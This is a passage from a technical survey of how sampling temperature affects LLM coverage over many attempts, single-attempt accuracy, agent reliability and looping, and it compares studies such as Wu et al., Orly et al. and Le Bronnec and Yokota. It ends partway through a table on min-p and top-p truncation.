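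Two recent methods that sample heavily use temperatures close to the Codex figure of 0.8. In one of them, Li and colleagues have a model write 16 programs per task at T = 0.7 and debug each one for up to two rounds. The method then picks a program by running the candidates on inputs chosen to tell them apart. It raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model on LiveCodeBench from 29.4 to 54.4 percent.

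Tang, Chen and Cavallaro (2025), in *CarBoN*, tested a baseline on mathematics tasks at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.6 and got the best overall results at 0.8. The baseline selects its final answer using scores from a reward model (a model trained to score reasoning), so the result depends on how often correct answers appear and how well the reward model recognizes them. The best temperature for coverage alone could be different.

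### The Codex pattern on newer models

On LiveCodeBench, the best temperature rose clearly with the number of attempts for only two of the four models that Orly and colleagues tested. On the mathematics and belief-tracking tasks it rose for all four, although only from 0.9 to 1.0 for Qwen3-8B on mathematics:

| Benchmark | Model | *k* = 1 | *k* = 16 | *k* = 256 | *k* = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
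| MATH-500 | GPT-OSS 20B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| MATH-500 | Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Hi-ToM | GPT-OSS 20B | 1.125 | 1.275 | 1.5 | 1.575 |
| Hi-ToM | Mistral 7B Instruct | 1.425 | 1.575 | 1.8 | 1.875 |
| Hi-ToM | Qwen3-8B | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Hi-ToM | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.575 |

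Guessing probably explains much of the very high values on Hi-ToM. Each task lists 15 options, and the grader counts the first one named in an output as the answer. Orly and colleagues also kept only the tasks that a model got right less than 30 percent of the time in a first round, even at its best temperature. A blind guess among 15 options is right about 7 percent of the time, and at least one of 16 such guesses is right 67 percent of the time. A temperature that makes the model's answers more like guesses can therefore do well on tasks where the model's usual answer is wrong.

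Programs are much harder to guess. The next table gives the percentage of LiveCodeBench tasks solved at a low, a moderate and a high temperature. As before, the percentages leave out tasks with a peak success rate below 0.1 percent.

| Model | *T* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 16 | *k* = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.3 | 18.6 | 38.0 | 66.0 |
| | 1.0 | 14.3 | 46.6 | 89.1 |
| | 1.5 | 5.2 | 27.3 | 65.9 |
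| Qwen3-8B | 0.1 | 58.5 | 67.4 | 75.4 |
| | 1.1 | 57.2 | 79.9 | 95.6 |
| | 2.5 | 32.6 | 69.0 | 84.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.1 | 34.4 | 61.1 | 81.4 |
| | 0.9 | 40.8 | 79.4 | 96.9 |
| | 1.7 | 10.1 | 42.0 | 60.2 |

Qwen3-8B scores about one percentage point higher at T = 0.1 than at T = 1.1 with a single attempt, but 20 points lower with 512. Raising Mistral's temperature to 1.0 lowers its score by four points with one attempt and raises it by 23 with 512. GPT-OSS 20B, by contrast, scores higher at T = 0.9 than at T = 0.1 at every number of attempts. The highest temperature in each group does worse than the moderate one throughout, so more attempts do not make up for too much randomness.

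### Different temperatures, different tasks

In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) tested whether a model solves different tasks at different temperatures. They ran Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, the 134 hardest tasks in MATH-500, 175 LiveCodeBench tasks and 200 Hi-ToM tasks. AIME is an American high-school competition with 30 hard problems a year, all with whole-number answers.

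For every task, they drew 1,024 outputs at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one output at T = 0, and checked them against known answers or private test cases. A task counted as solved if any of the 12,289 outputs was correct. Each cell in the table gives two coverage percentages, the first for the 1,024 outputs at T = 0.6, which they treat as the default setting, and the second for all temperatures together.

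| Benchmark | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 20.0 → 36.7 | 46.7 → 50.0 | 60.0 → 73.3 | 60.0 → 66.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 → 30.0 | 43.3 → 50.0 | 66.7 → 76.7 | 73.3 → 80.0 |
| MATH-500 (hardest) | 88.1 → 94.0 | 92.5 → 95.5 | 95.5 → 98.5 | 97.0 → 97.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.7 → 31.4 | 29.7 → 35.4 | 36.0 → 40.0 | 32.6 → 40.0 |
| Hi-ToM | 71.5 → 82.5 | 37.0 → 55.0 | 83.0 → 92.0 | 93.0 → 95.5 |

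The average gain is 7.3 percentage points. Each AIME task counts for 3.3 points, so the smallest model's gain on AIME, the largest there, is a difference of five tasks. The largest gain overall is 18 points, on Hi-ToM. At T = 0.6, the smallest model scored almost twice as high on Hi-ToM as the next larger model. Wu and colleagues say that weaker models occasionally solve Hi-ToM tasks for spurious reasons. Without Hi-ToM, the average gain is 6.6 points.

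To see where the gain came from, Wu and colleagues compared each task's success rate at two temperatures. Models usually solved the easy tasks at both temperatures, and solved the medium ones less often but still at both. They solved the hard tasks only occasionally, at one temperature and not the other, and never solved the rest. The hard tasks account for the extra coverage but barely affect average accuracy. Average accuracy depends mostly on the easy tasks, so for Qwen3-4B it was nearly the same at every temperature.

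Wu and colleagues also looked for a pattern in which temperatures suit which tasks. With Qwen3-4B, no single temperature was best for all 60 AIME tasks. On one task, success was practically certain after about 128 samples at T = 1.1 and after about 256 at T = 0.7.

Another task, which asks how often sin(7π sin(5*x*)) equals zero between 0 and 2π, showed the opposite pattern. At T = 0.7, two of 1,024 outputs got it right by working out that sin(5*x*) must be a multiple of one seventh and counting the solutions for each multiple. At T = 0.9, no output did this, and the typical attempt listed approximate crossing points and guessed the total.

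Wu and colleagues found no consistent link between higher temperatures and better reasoning. They recommend dividing the samples evenly among several temperatures rather than simply raising the temperature.

Wu and colleagues also ran a control for the number of samples. They drew 13,312 samples per task from Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025 at T = 0.7. After a check of the reasoning excluded some lucky answers, the model had solved no more tasks than it had with 1,024 samples. Sampling at several temperatures solved two more tasks. They conclude that coverage at one temperature plateaus, and that adding other temperatures can raise it.

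### How much chance and extra samples explain

The main comparison gives the mixed scheme twelve times as many samples as the baseline, which alone would raise coverage. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of solving a task at every temperature. The model would solve the task at least once 63 percent of the time under the baseline, and almost always under the mixed scheme. When only the mixed scheme produced a solution, the task would seem to need a particular temperature, even though temperature made no difference.

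The run with 13,312 samples removes this problem, but only for one of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. It also makes the gain smaller. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B solved 18 of the 30 tasks at T = 0.6 and 22 with all the temperatures together. If the mixed scheme solved two more tasks than T = 0.7, then T = 0.7 solved 20, and raising the fixed temperature from 0.6 to 0.7 gave half of the gain without mixing or extra samples.

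The case for mixing temperatures then rests on the other two tasks. After the first 1,024 samples at T = 0.7, another 12,288 samples at that temperature solved no new tasks, while 11,265 samples at the remaining temperatures solved two.

If temperature made no difference, a single success would fall in the second search 48 percent of the time, and two successes would both fall there 23 percent of the time. If the model solved each task only once, successes that appear only in the second search are therefore weak evidence that temperature matters. The evidence would be much stronger if the model had solved the same task repeatedly, because five successes on one task would all fall in the second search by chance only about 2.5 percent of the time.

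Even if the two tasks are solved more often at another temperature, it may be the same temperature for both. The control used only T = 0.7, so a long run at T = 1.0 or 1.1 might have solved all 22 tasks without any mixing. Wu and colleagues report one result that suggests this. When they added temperatures one at a time, they needed fewer to reach full coverage if they started from the high end.

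The task about the zeros of the sine function is also weaker evidence than it looks. If its true success rate was 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, a batch of 1,024 samples at T = 0.9 would contain no success about 13 percent of the time. Two successes could easily come from a lower true rate, such as 1 in 1,024, at which a batch would contain no success 37 percent of the time. If that rate held at all twelve temperatures, four of the twelve batches would contain no success on average, and the chance of at least one success in every batch would be under half a percent. Some tasks would therefore appear solvable only at certain temperatures even if temperature had no effect on them.

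Easy tasks can seem to have a best temperature for the same reason. If a model solves a task 90 percent of the time at every temperature, the best of twelve batches of 1,024 samples will beat the worst by about three percentage points on average. The best measured temperature would then vary widely from task to task because of noise alone.

The plateau has a similar weakness, because only ten tasks were left to solve at T = 0.7. A task with a success rate of 1 in 4,000 would have had a 96 percent chance of being solved at least once in 13,312 samples, so the ten tasks probably all have lower success rates or need a different temperature. With so few tasks left, a long stretch without a new success is unsurprising and does not conflict with the steady growth that Brown and colleagues saw on larger benchmarks.

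The best temperature does seem to vary by task. On the harder programming tasks, Orly and colleagues drew around 10,000 samples per temperature, and their curves still peak at clearly different temperatures for different tasks. With that many samples, a success rate of 2 in 1,024 produces about 20 successes, and a batch with no successes is practically impossible. It remains unclear how many more tasks a model would solve at least once if a user mixed temperatures without drawing more samples.

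### Mixing temperatures on an equal budget

Orly and colleagues answer this by comparing different ways to spend the same number of attempts. Suppose a user makes *K*<sub>1</sub> attempts at the first temperature, *K*<sub>2</sub> at the second, and so on, and that the model's success rates on a task at those temperatures are *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on. The probability of solving the task at least once is

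$$1 - \prod_j (1-p_j)^{K_j}$$

The best mix divides the attempts so that the average of this quantity over all tasks is as high as possible. If fractional attempts are allowed, the problem is convex, so any division that small changes cannot improve is the best overall. A computer can therefore reliably find the best fractional mix and then round it to whole attempts.

The table gives the percentage of LiveCodeBench tasks solved with this mix, with an even spread over all the temperatures tested, with the best single temperature for the given number of attempts, and with Wu and colleagues' baseline of T = 0.6. Orly and colleagues chose the temperatures for each task using only the other tasks, to avoid inflating the percentages in the last two columns.

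| Model | *k* | T = 0.6 | Even spread | Best single | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 16 | 78.8 | 76.2 | 79.6 | 79.6 |
| | 512 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 16 | 45.7 | 41.9 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| | 512 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 89.1 | 89.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 77.6 | 76.4 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| | 512 | 93.0 | 93.1 | 95.4 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16 | 36.0 | 23.9 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
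| | 512 | 83.6 | 75.8 | 84.6 | 83.7 |

The best mix of temperatures is rarely better than the best single temperature. In the detailed LiveCodeBench results, which go up to 512 attempts, it is better by at most about one percentage point. For Qwen3-0.6B, the mix is slightly worse in the table, probably because 85 tasks are too few to choose a mix that also works well on new tasks.

Mixing looks better when compared with one temperature used for every number of attempts. In Mistral's LiveCodeBench results, Orly and colleagues report that the best mix beats each fixed temperature by about 10 percent for at least some numbers of attempts. That gap is close to a worst case. Up to 512 attempts, a fixed T = 0.6 stays within about 7 percent of the mix for Mistral. A fixed T = 0.9 stays within half a percent for GPT-OSS 20B, and a fixed T = 1.1 stays within about 2 percent for Qwen3-8B.

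Wu and colleagues recommend the even spread. With 512 attempts, it matches their T = 0.6 baseline for two models, does slightly worse for GPT-OSS 20B, and does much worse for Qwen3-0.6B. Much of their 7.3-point gain may therefore come from the extra samples.

However, this comparison is somewhat unfair to the even spread, because Orly and colleagues spread the attempts over temperatures up to 2.0 for three of the models and 4.2 for Qwen3-8B, while Wu and colleagues stopped at 1.2. Qwen3-0.6B solves almost nothing at T = 2.0, so attempts there are mostly wasted. An even spread over a narrower range would do better, and it remains a reasonable choice for a user who has no similar tasks for tuning a single temperature.

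Mixing temperatures adds so little because attempts at the wrong temperature rarely succeed. Suppose two tasks each have a peak success rate of 2 percent, and each is almost never solved at the other's best temperature. If 100 attempts per task are split evenly between the two temperatures, each task gets 50 attempts at its best temperature and has a 64 percent chance of being solved at least once. If a temperature in between has a 1.2 percent success rate on both tasks, using it for all 100 attempts raises that chance to 70 percent. If its success rate is only 0.8 percent, the chance is 55 percent and splitting is better.

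In general, splitting samples between two temperatures works better than using one compromise temperature only if the peak success rate is more than about twice the rate at the compromise. Orly and colleagues calculate that this threshold drops to about 1.65 times for bell-shaped curves, because the model still occasionally solves each task at the other task's best temperature. Most temperature profiles are wide enough for a compromise to work well.

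Both teams agree that tasks differ in their best temperatures, that easy tasks tolerate a wide range, and that the hardest tasks overlap least in the temperatures that suit them. On MATH-500, Orly and colleagues grouped tasks by hardness and looked for the temperature that suited the most tasks in each group. In the groups where a shared temperature worked least well, which were among the hardest, between a third and two thirds of the tasks reached at least half of their peak success rate at that temperature. Both teams also agree that a higher temperature is not always better, because individual tasks vary widely around the average trend.

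Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the choice of tasks. Wu and colleagues' argument is mostly about tasks with success rates near or below the 0.1 percent cutoff that Orly and colleagues used. For example, a task with a success rate of 1 in 2,000 has a 40 percent chance of being solved in 1,024 attempts and a 99.8 percent chance in 12,289. The finding that mixing helps only slightly is therefore well supported for tasks that a model can solve within about a thousand attempts, but not for much harder ones.

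The models in both studies are also small. The largest has 20 billion parameters, and several have fewer than two billion. The best temperature varies so much among these models that the exact values are unlikely to carry over to much larger ones.

### Larger models and tasks with several useful answers

In *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026) tested larger models: Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They ran each at temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2, with and without a long chain of reasoning before the answer. The tasks involved designing molecules with given properties, repairing security flaws in software, writing test inputs that expose bugs, listing possible diagnoses for a patient, and finding evidence for a complex question.

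A task of this kind can have many useful answers, so Le Bronnec and Yokota use a measure called validated task coverage, which credits each distinct useful result only once. In molecule design, two molecules with the same core structure count as one result. In bug finding, the score is the share of known bug types that the model's test inputs expose. Le Bronnec and Yokota identified 6,422 bug types across 188 programming problems by running incorrect programs and recording which tests each one failed.

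Experiments that look for several useful results, such as different types of bug, use nearly the same mathematics as pass@k. For each result, they estimate the probability that at least one of *k* attempts finds it, then add up these probabilities, sometimes giving more weight to results that matter more. Each bug type therefore behaves like a separate task, and some types are much easier to expose than others. The best temperature for a single task is the same for any number of attempts when the task has one correct answer, but it can rise with the number of attempts when there are several useful answers, because the common ones turn up anyway and a higher temperature may make the rare ones more frequent.

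Le Bronnec and Yokota compared T = 0.6 with T = 1.2 in 40 cases, one for each combination of model, reasoning setting and field. The higher temperature increased validated task coverage in 38 cases, and in 25 of those it also lowered the average quality of a single attempt. The table gives examples from the setting without a long chain of reasoning, with the value at T = 0.6 before the value at T = 1.2.

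| Field and model | Quality of one attempt | Validated task coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Bug finding, Qwen3.6-27B | 97.0 → 96.4% of tests useful | 68.0 → 76.3% of bug types in 5 attempts |
| Bug finding, GLM-4.7 | 94.8 → 93.9% of tests useful | 83.5 → 88.3% of bug types in 5 attempts |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3.6-27B | 21.7 → 18.5% of diagnoses on the reference list | 33.1 → 35.7% of the list in 5 attempts |
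| Molecules, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 30.3 → 29.8% meet the specification | 3.32 → 4.36 core structures in 20 attempts |
| Molecules, GLM-4.7 | 32.6 → 27.2% meet the specification | 4.65 → 4.55 core structures in 20 attempts |

In bug finding, the model loses less than one percentage point of quality and finds clearly more bug types. Coverage fell in two cases, both in molecule design. One is the last row, where GLM-4.7 produced so many more unsuitable molecules that the extra variety didn't make up for them. The other is Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning, which found 5.54 core structures at T = 0.6, 5.81 at T = 1.0 and 5.52 at T = 1.2, so its best temperature for molecule design is probably between 0.6 and 1.2.

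The results for evidence search closely resemble the Codex finding. Across all the models and settings, GLM-4.7 without reasoning at T = 0.6 performed best after one attempt, and the same model at T = 1.2 performed best after ten.

These comparisons used only five to twenty attempts per task and no temperature above 1.2. Every run also used a top-p of 0.95, which removes the least likely tokens and probably reduces the harm from a higher temperature. The gains might be smaller, or turn into losses, without that cutoff.

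Le Bronnec and Yokota also tried to increase variety by showing the model its earlier answers and telling it to produce something different, with the temperature fixed at 1.0. Compared with the same number of independent attempts, this raised validated task coverage by an average of 8 percent in evidence search and 16 percent in molecule design. The effect in molecule design ranged from a 22 percent loss to a 47 percent gain, depending on the model and reasoning setting. The method made almost no difference in bug finding and lowered coverage by 8 percent in diagnosis and 12 percent in software repair.

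## What extra randomness costs on easy tasks and single attempts

Someone who uses only a model's first answer doesn't benefit from better coverage over many attempts, so what matters to them is how much a higher temperature lowers accuracy. On tasks with short answers, most models lose little or no accuracy up to about T = 1, but often lose a great deal above it. Accuracy starts to fall at lower temperatures for some models and on longer outputs, and the loss is larger when the model has to succeed every time.

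Even a tiny model shows the trade-off between accuracy and variety. Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, trained a two-layer model to find paths through a graph and sampled 3,000 paths at each of several temperatures from 0 to 3. As the temperature rose, a smaller share of the paths was valid, while the number of different valid paths peaked at an intermediate temperature.

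### Average accuracy often barely changes up to T = 1

Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, tested nine models, now several generations old, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2. The models answered 100 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks, ten times each, at temperatures from 0 to 1. No model's accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount. They tested only GPT-3.5 above T = 1, where its accuracy fell quickly and reached zero at about T = 1.6, with incoherent text. They recommend T = 0 for problem solving because it makes answers more reproducible without reducing accuracy.

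The evidence that scores don't change with temperature is weaker than it sounds. Most models' scores fell slightly as the temperature rose. The statistical test also treats scores at different temperatures as coming from different questions, although the questions were the same, which makes small losses hard to detect. For seven of the nine models, the p-value (the probability of differences at least this large arising by chance) was above 0.95, which would be very unlikely if the questions really had been different.

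Average accuracy can also stay the same while results on individual questions change a lot. Renze and Guven found such changes in two of the ten subjects, legal analytic reasoning and SAT mathematics, when they tested GPT-3.5 on a longer exam of 1,000 questions. At T = 0, the model tended to get a question right every time or wrong every time. At higher temperatures, it more often got the same question right on some attempts and wrong on others.

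Suppose greedy decoding gets 70 of 100 questions right. At temperature 1, the success rate falls from 100 to 91 percent on those 70 questions and rises from 0 to 21 percent on the other 30. Average accuracy stays at 70 percent. But with eight attempts per question, the share of questions solved at least once rises from 70 to 95 percent, and the share solved all eight times falls from 70 to 33 percent.

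Some newer models' average scores also change little with temperature. In *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered questions about the code in seven software repositories. It got 67 percent right at T = 0 and 68 percent at T = 1, and its score didn't fall on any of the repositories. *3DCodeBench* (2026) tested three Gemini 3 models on writing code that builds 3D objects. The strongest, Pro, scored about the same from T = 0 to T = 1.5 and dropped only at T = 2. Flash Lite did best at T = 0.7 and got worse above T = 1.

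### Some models lose much more than others

In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) found clear losses from extra randomness below T = 1. They asked models to write simulations of mechanical systems, such as a Newton's cradle, and compared each simulation with an expert's version. Six open models did about 1,000 of these tasks at each of twelve temperatures between 0 and 1.

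Four of the six models scored lower as the temperature rose when they did little or no reasoning before answering. The other two, both Gemma 4 models, hardly changed. The largest drop was in the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3, whose score fell from 54 percent at T = 0 to 42 percent at T = 1, far too much to be due to chance.

One of the four, GPT-OSS 20B, did better at higher temperatures when it was set to reason for longer, probably because a model that reasons at length has a chance to notice and correct mistakes, unlike one that writes the program immediately. Low temperatures can also trap reasoning models in loops, as described below.

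*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) tested thirteen open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on 50 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 50 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10. Most of the loss came above T = 1.0, and at T = 1.0 only Llama-3.1-8B had clearly lost accuracy, by about 8 points.

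The six fragile models mostly failed by not answering. The share of outputs that ran to the length limit or contained no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, while the share with a wrong answer did not rise. The answers Llama-3.1-8B finished at T = 1.3 were about as accurate as those it gave under greedy decoding. This fits Du, Yang and Welleck's model, in which one mistake makes the next more likely.

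The length limit may explain part of the losses for two of the fragile models, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. At T = 0.7, they already reached the limit on 47 and 29 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions, respectively, which usually indicates wordy rather than nonsensical output. All 50 MMLU-Pro questions were about business, so the sizes of the losses may not apply to other subjects.

### Longer outputs fail at lower temperatures

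A small risk of error at each token does more damage in a longer output. When La Rosa raised the temperature to 2 for three of the models, each collapsed earlier on MMLU-Pro than on GSM8K, where answers are about half as long.

Agents produce much longer outputs because they work in many steps, each of which adds to the text they continue from. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on real bug reports, with up to 500 steps to fix each bug. With no cut-off for unlikely tokens, Qwen3.5-9B fixed 46 percent of 50 bugs at T = 1 and none at T = 1.5. In a related test at T = 2, the agents' commands turned into garbled text within a few turns.

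The drop was smaller when the model only had to write a program. Qwen3.8-27B solved 61 to 64 percent of LiveCodeBench tasks at temperatures up to 1 when it reasoned at length first. At a temperature of 1.3 and a top-p of 0.95, it solved 51 percent.

High temperatures also do more harm when the input is long. Roush and colleagues hid 16 values in novels and asked models to find them. At T = 1.5, with weak or no cut-offs, models lost more accuracy as the text got longer, up to a million tokens. They explain that models are less certain of the answer in a longer text, so a higher temperature more often produces a wrong digit.

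Within the usual range, the best temperature for agents depends on the model. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) compared two unnamed models at temperatures from 0.55 to 1.15. One did best at about 0.85 to 1.0, and the other at 0.55, the lowest temperature tested.

### Two kinds of difficulty

Few experiments report losses separately for easy and hard tasks, and those that do seem to conflict. Slocum and colleagues compared a model trained on human preferences in the standard way with versions that used a higher temperature. The standard model had a much higher one-attempt success rate on easy and medium problems, but the gap was smaller on hard ones. This matches the earlier example of a test with easy and hard tasks, where a higher temperature lowers success the most on the easy ones.

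*The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) found the opposite with Phi-4, which had to convert nested expressions into a form that could be converted back. On expressions two levels deep, accuracy stayed between 53 and 63 percent at every temperature from 0 to 1. On expressions five levels deep, it fell from 34.6 percent at temperature 0 to 12.7 percent at temperature 1.

The difference probably lies in what makes the tasks hard. A deeply nested expression requires many exact steps in a row, and a higher temperature makes an error more likely at each step. A higher temperature can help when a task is hard because the model's most probable approach is wrong. Users therefore can't decide whether to raise the temperature from a low success rate alone.

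### Why reliability suffers more than accuracy

Suppose a higher temperature lowers a task's success rate on a single attempt from 95 to 80 percent. The chance of eight successes in a row then falls from 66 to 17 percent, but the chance of at least one success in eight attempts stays above 99.99 percent.

For a whole test, the effect of temperature on pass^k is

$$\frac{d\,\text{pass}^k}{dT} = k\,\mathbb{E}\left[p^{\,k-1}\,\frac{dp}{dT}\right]$$

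This is Jeong's formula for pass@k with *p* in place of 1 − *p*, so easy tasks now matter most. With eight attempts, lowering the success rate by one point on a task with *p* = 0.95 reduces its pass^8 by about 5.6 points. Raising it by one point on a task with *p* = 0.5 adds only about 0.06 points. Gains on hard tasks therefore offset very little of the loss on easy ones.

Since *p*<sup>*k*</sup> is never larger than *p*, pass^k cannot exceed average accuracy. The two are equal only if every task either always succeeds or always fails, as would happen with perfectly repeatable greedy decoding. If temperature left average accuracy unchanged, T = 0 would be the most reliable setting. In practice, at T = 0 agents still vary between runs and some models are less accurate.

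### Agents vary between runs even at T = 0

Current agents often solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. *E-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-step jobs in software products and requires the final state to be exactly right. Kimi-K3, the best of eleven models, solved 87.6 percent of the tasks in at least one of three attempts but only 58.8 percent in all three. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 83.0 and 57.6 percent.

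Agents that operate a computer through its screen show a similar gap. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78 percent of tasks at least once in ten attempts and about 36 percent in all ten.

Temperature does not cause all of this inconsistency. When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on τ-bench, its pass^8 was far below its pass@1 even though they ran the agent at T = 0. Another model played the customer at T = 1, so the agent received differently worded messages on each attempt. The agent's inconsistency came largely from how it handled those differences in wording.

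In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task, at T = 0 wherever the model allowed it. They scored consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the success rate estimated from the five runs. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five. Consistency was low for all the models, and newer models were not reliably better. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

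Even the model's own text can vary at T = 0. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why, drawing on work by He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. A model's output can therefore depend on how many other people are using it at the time.

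These rounding differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text depends on that choice. Rounding also affects sampling at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it hardly changes token probabilities near 0 or 1 but noticeably changes those between 0.2 and 0.8. Users often cannot control the hardware conditions involved, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out.

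Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed both kinds of variation from three small open models by setting the temperature to 0 and using software whose results don't depend on the batch. The table compares the results, in percent, with those from ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.7.

| Model | pass@1, sampling | pass@1, T = 0 | pass^3, sampling | pass^3, T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA | 22.6 | 25.9 | 12.5 | 18.0 |
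| UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3 | 29.0 | 15.2 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9 | 29.3 | 22.2 | 16.6 |

Two of the models became more reliable and one became less so. All three still had a lower pass^3 than pass@1, presumably because the computer they were operating did not behave the same way on every run.

Other changes mattered at least as much. Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 from 61 to 56 percent. Rewriting the instructions to state exactly what counted as success raised the GPT-5 agent's pass^3 from 45 to 58 percent. In *OpenApps* (2025), agents did reasonably well at many temperatures, but variations in the apps they used could move an agent's success rate on a task from 0 to 100 percent.

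### When low temperature is the less reliable choice

Google warns against using temperatures below 1.0 with Gemini 3. In its guide, it advises even developers who chose a low temperature to get repeatable outputs to remove the setting. Other providers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026).

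Tests of Gemini 3 models partly support the warning. On a step-ordering task in *StepBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand procedures, Gemini 3 Flash produced 440 unreadable answers at T = 0 and 57 at T = 1. Its accuracy hardly changed, at 58.7 percent at T = 0 and 59.4 percent at T = 1. In *3DCodeBench*, Flash Lite's reasoning became much longer at T = 0, averaging about 63,000 tokens per task, which makes greedy decoding expensive even when the results are acceptable.

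The effect is clearer in some open models. *Ceiling-Clipped Acceptance Histograms Indicate Stranded Speed-up in Block-Diffusion Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B produced runaway responses on 36 to 38 percent of AIME problems under greedy decoding, but almost never at T = 1. Looping is sometimes too rare to matter, though. In *ToolFailBench* (2026), sampling reduced QwQ-32B's repetitive outputs from 34 to 22 per thousand, but its main tool-use score stayed at about 75.5 percent.

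*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models damaged by compression to two bits per weight. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 increased the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 60.6 to 65.0 percent and reduced the share of looping outputs from 28.8 to 18.0 percent. The higher temperature did not help the smaller Qwen3-8B, which was badly damaged. That model scored only 16 to 17 percent at both temperatures, and nearly all its outputs looped or ran to the length limit.

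Looping is mainly a problem on hard tasks. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* counts an output as looping if the same 30-token sequence appears at least 20 times. With greedy decoding on AIME problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenThinker3 looped on 13 percent of its easier problems and 51 percent of its harder ones. Overall, it looped in 30 percent of outputs, compared with 4 percent for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on. The paper attributes loops largely to imperfect learning.

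Greedy decoding can get stuck repeating itself when a model cannot identify the correct next step. Suppose that at one point in a proof, the training examples take the correct step 70 percent of the time and restate an earlier fact 30 percent of the time. If the model cannot distinguish the correct step from four others, it splits the 70 percent evenly, giving each 14 percent. Restating the fact, at 30 percent, is then the most probable choice. Greedy decoding restates it, returns to the same point and restates it again, and each repetition makes the next more likely.

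At T = 1, the model tries one of the five steps 70 percent of the time, so it usually escapes the loop. But it picks the correct step only 14 percent of the time and may need many attempts to find it. This helps explain why OpenThinker3's outputs stayed longer than QwQ-32B's even at temperatures where the looping had largely stopped.

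## Methods that try to keep the gain without the loss

A user with a reliable verifier can get nearly all the coverage of a high temperature and nearly all the first-attempt accuracy of a low one. Rare correct outputs are much less useful when the user has to find them among many wrong ones without a verifier. Other methods vary the randomness within each output, trying to allow it only where it is likely to help.

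### Cutting off unlikely tokens

In the geometry example at T = 2, 45 percent of outputs used coordinates, the approach that worked, but nearly all of them failed because of errors in the 500 tokens that followed.

Min-p can prevent these slips. With a threshold of 0.1, it discards every token less than a tenth as probable as the top one and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. At T = 2, each slip token has a probability of about 1 percent and the top token about 99 percent, so min-p always discards the slip. It keeps both approaches because their probabilities are similar. The success rate at T = 2 is then 45 percent, compared with a best rate of about 38 percent without a cut-off.

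Randomness can also make the model choose the wrong approach, and the cut-off does nothing to prevent this. If synthetic geometry is the approach that works, greedy decoding succeeds every time, while sampling at T = 2 with min-p succeeds only 55 percent of the time.

A top-p of 0.9 would also remove the slips here, since the top token alone has a probability above 90 percent. The two methods differ when the tail contains very many tokens. Suppose, as before, that one token is right and 50,000 equally likely wrong tokens have a combined probability of 0.01 percent at T = 1. The table shows the right token's probability, in percent, at higher temperatures.

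| *T* | No cut-off | Top-p of 0.9 | Min-p of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 98.5 | 100 | 100 |
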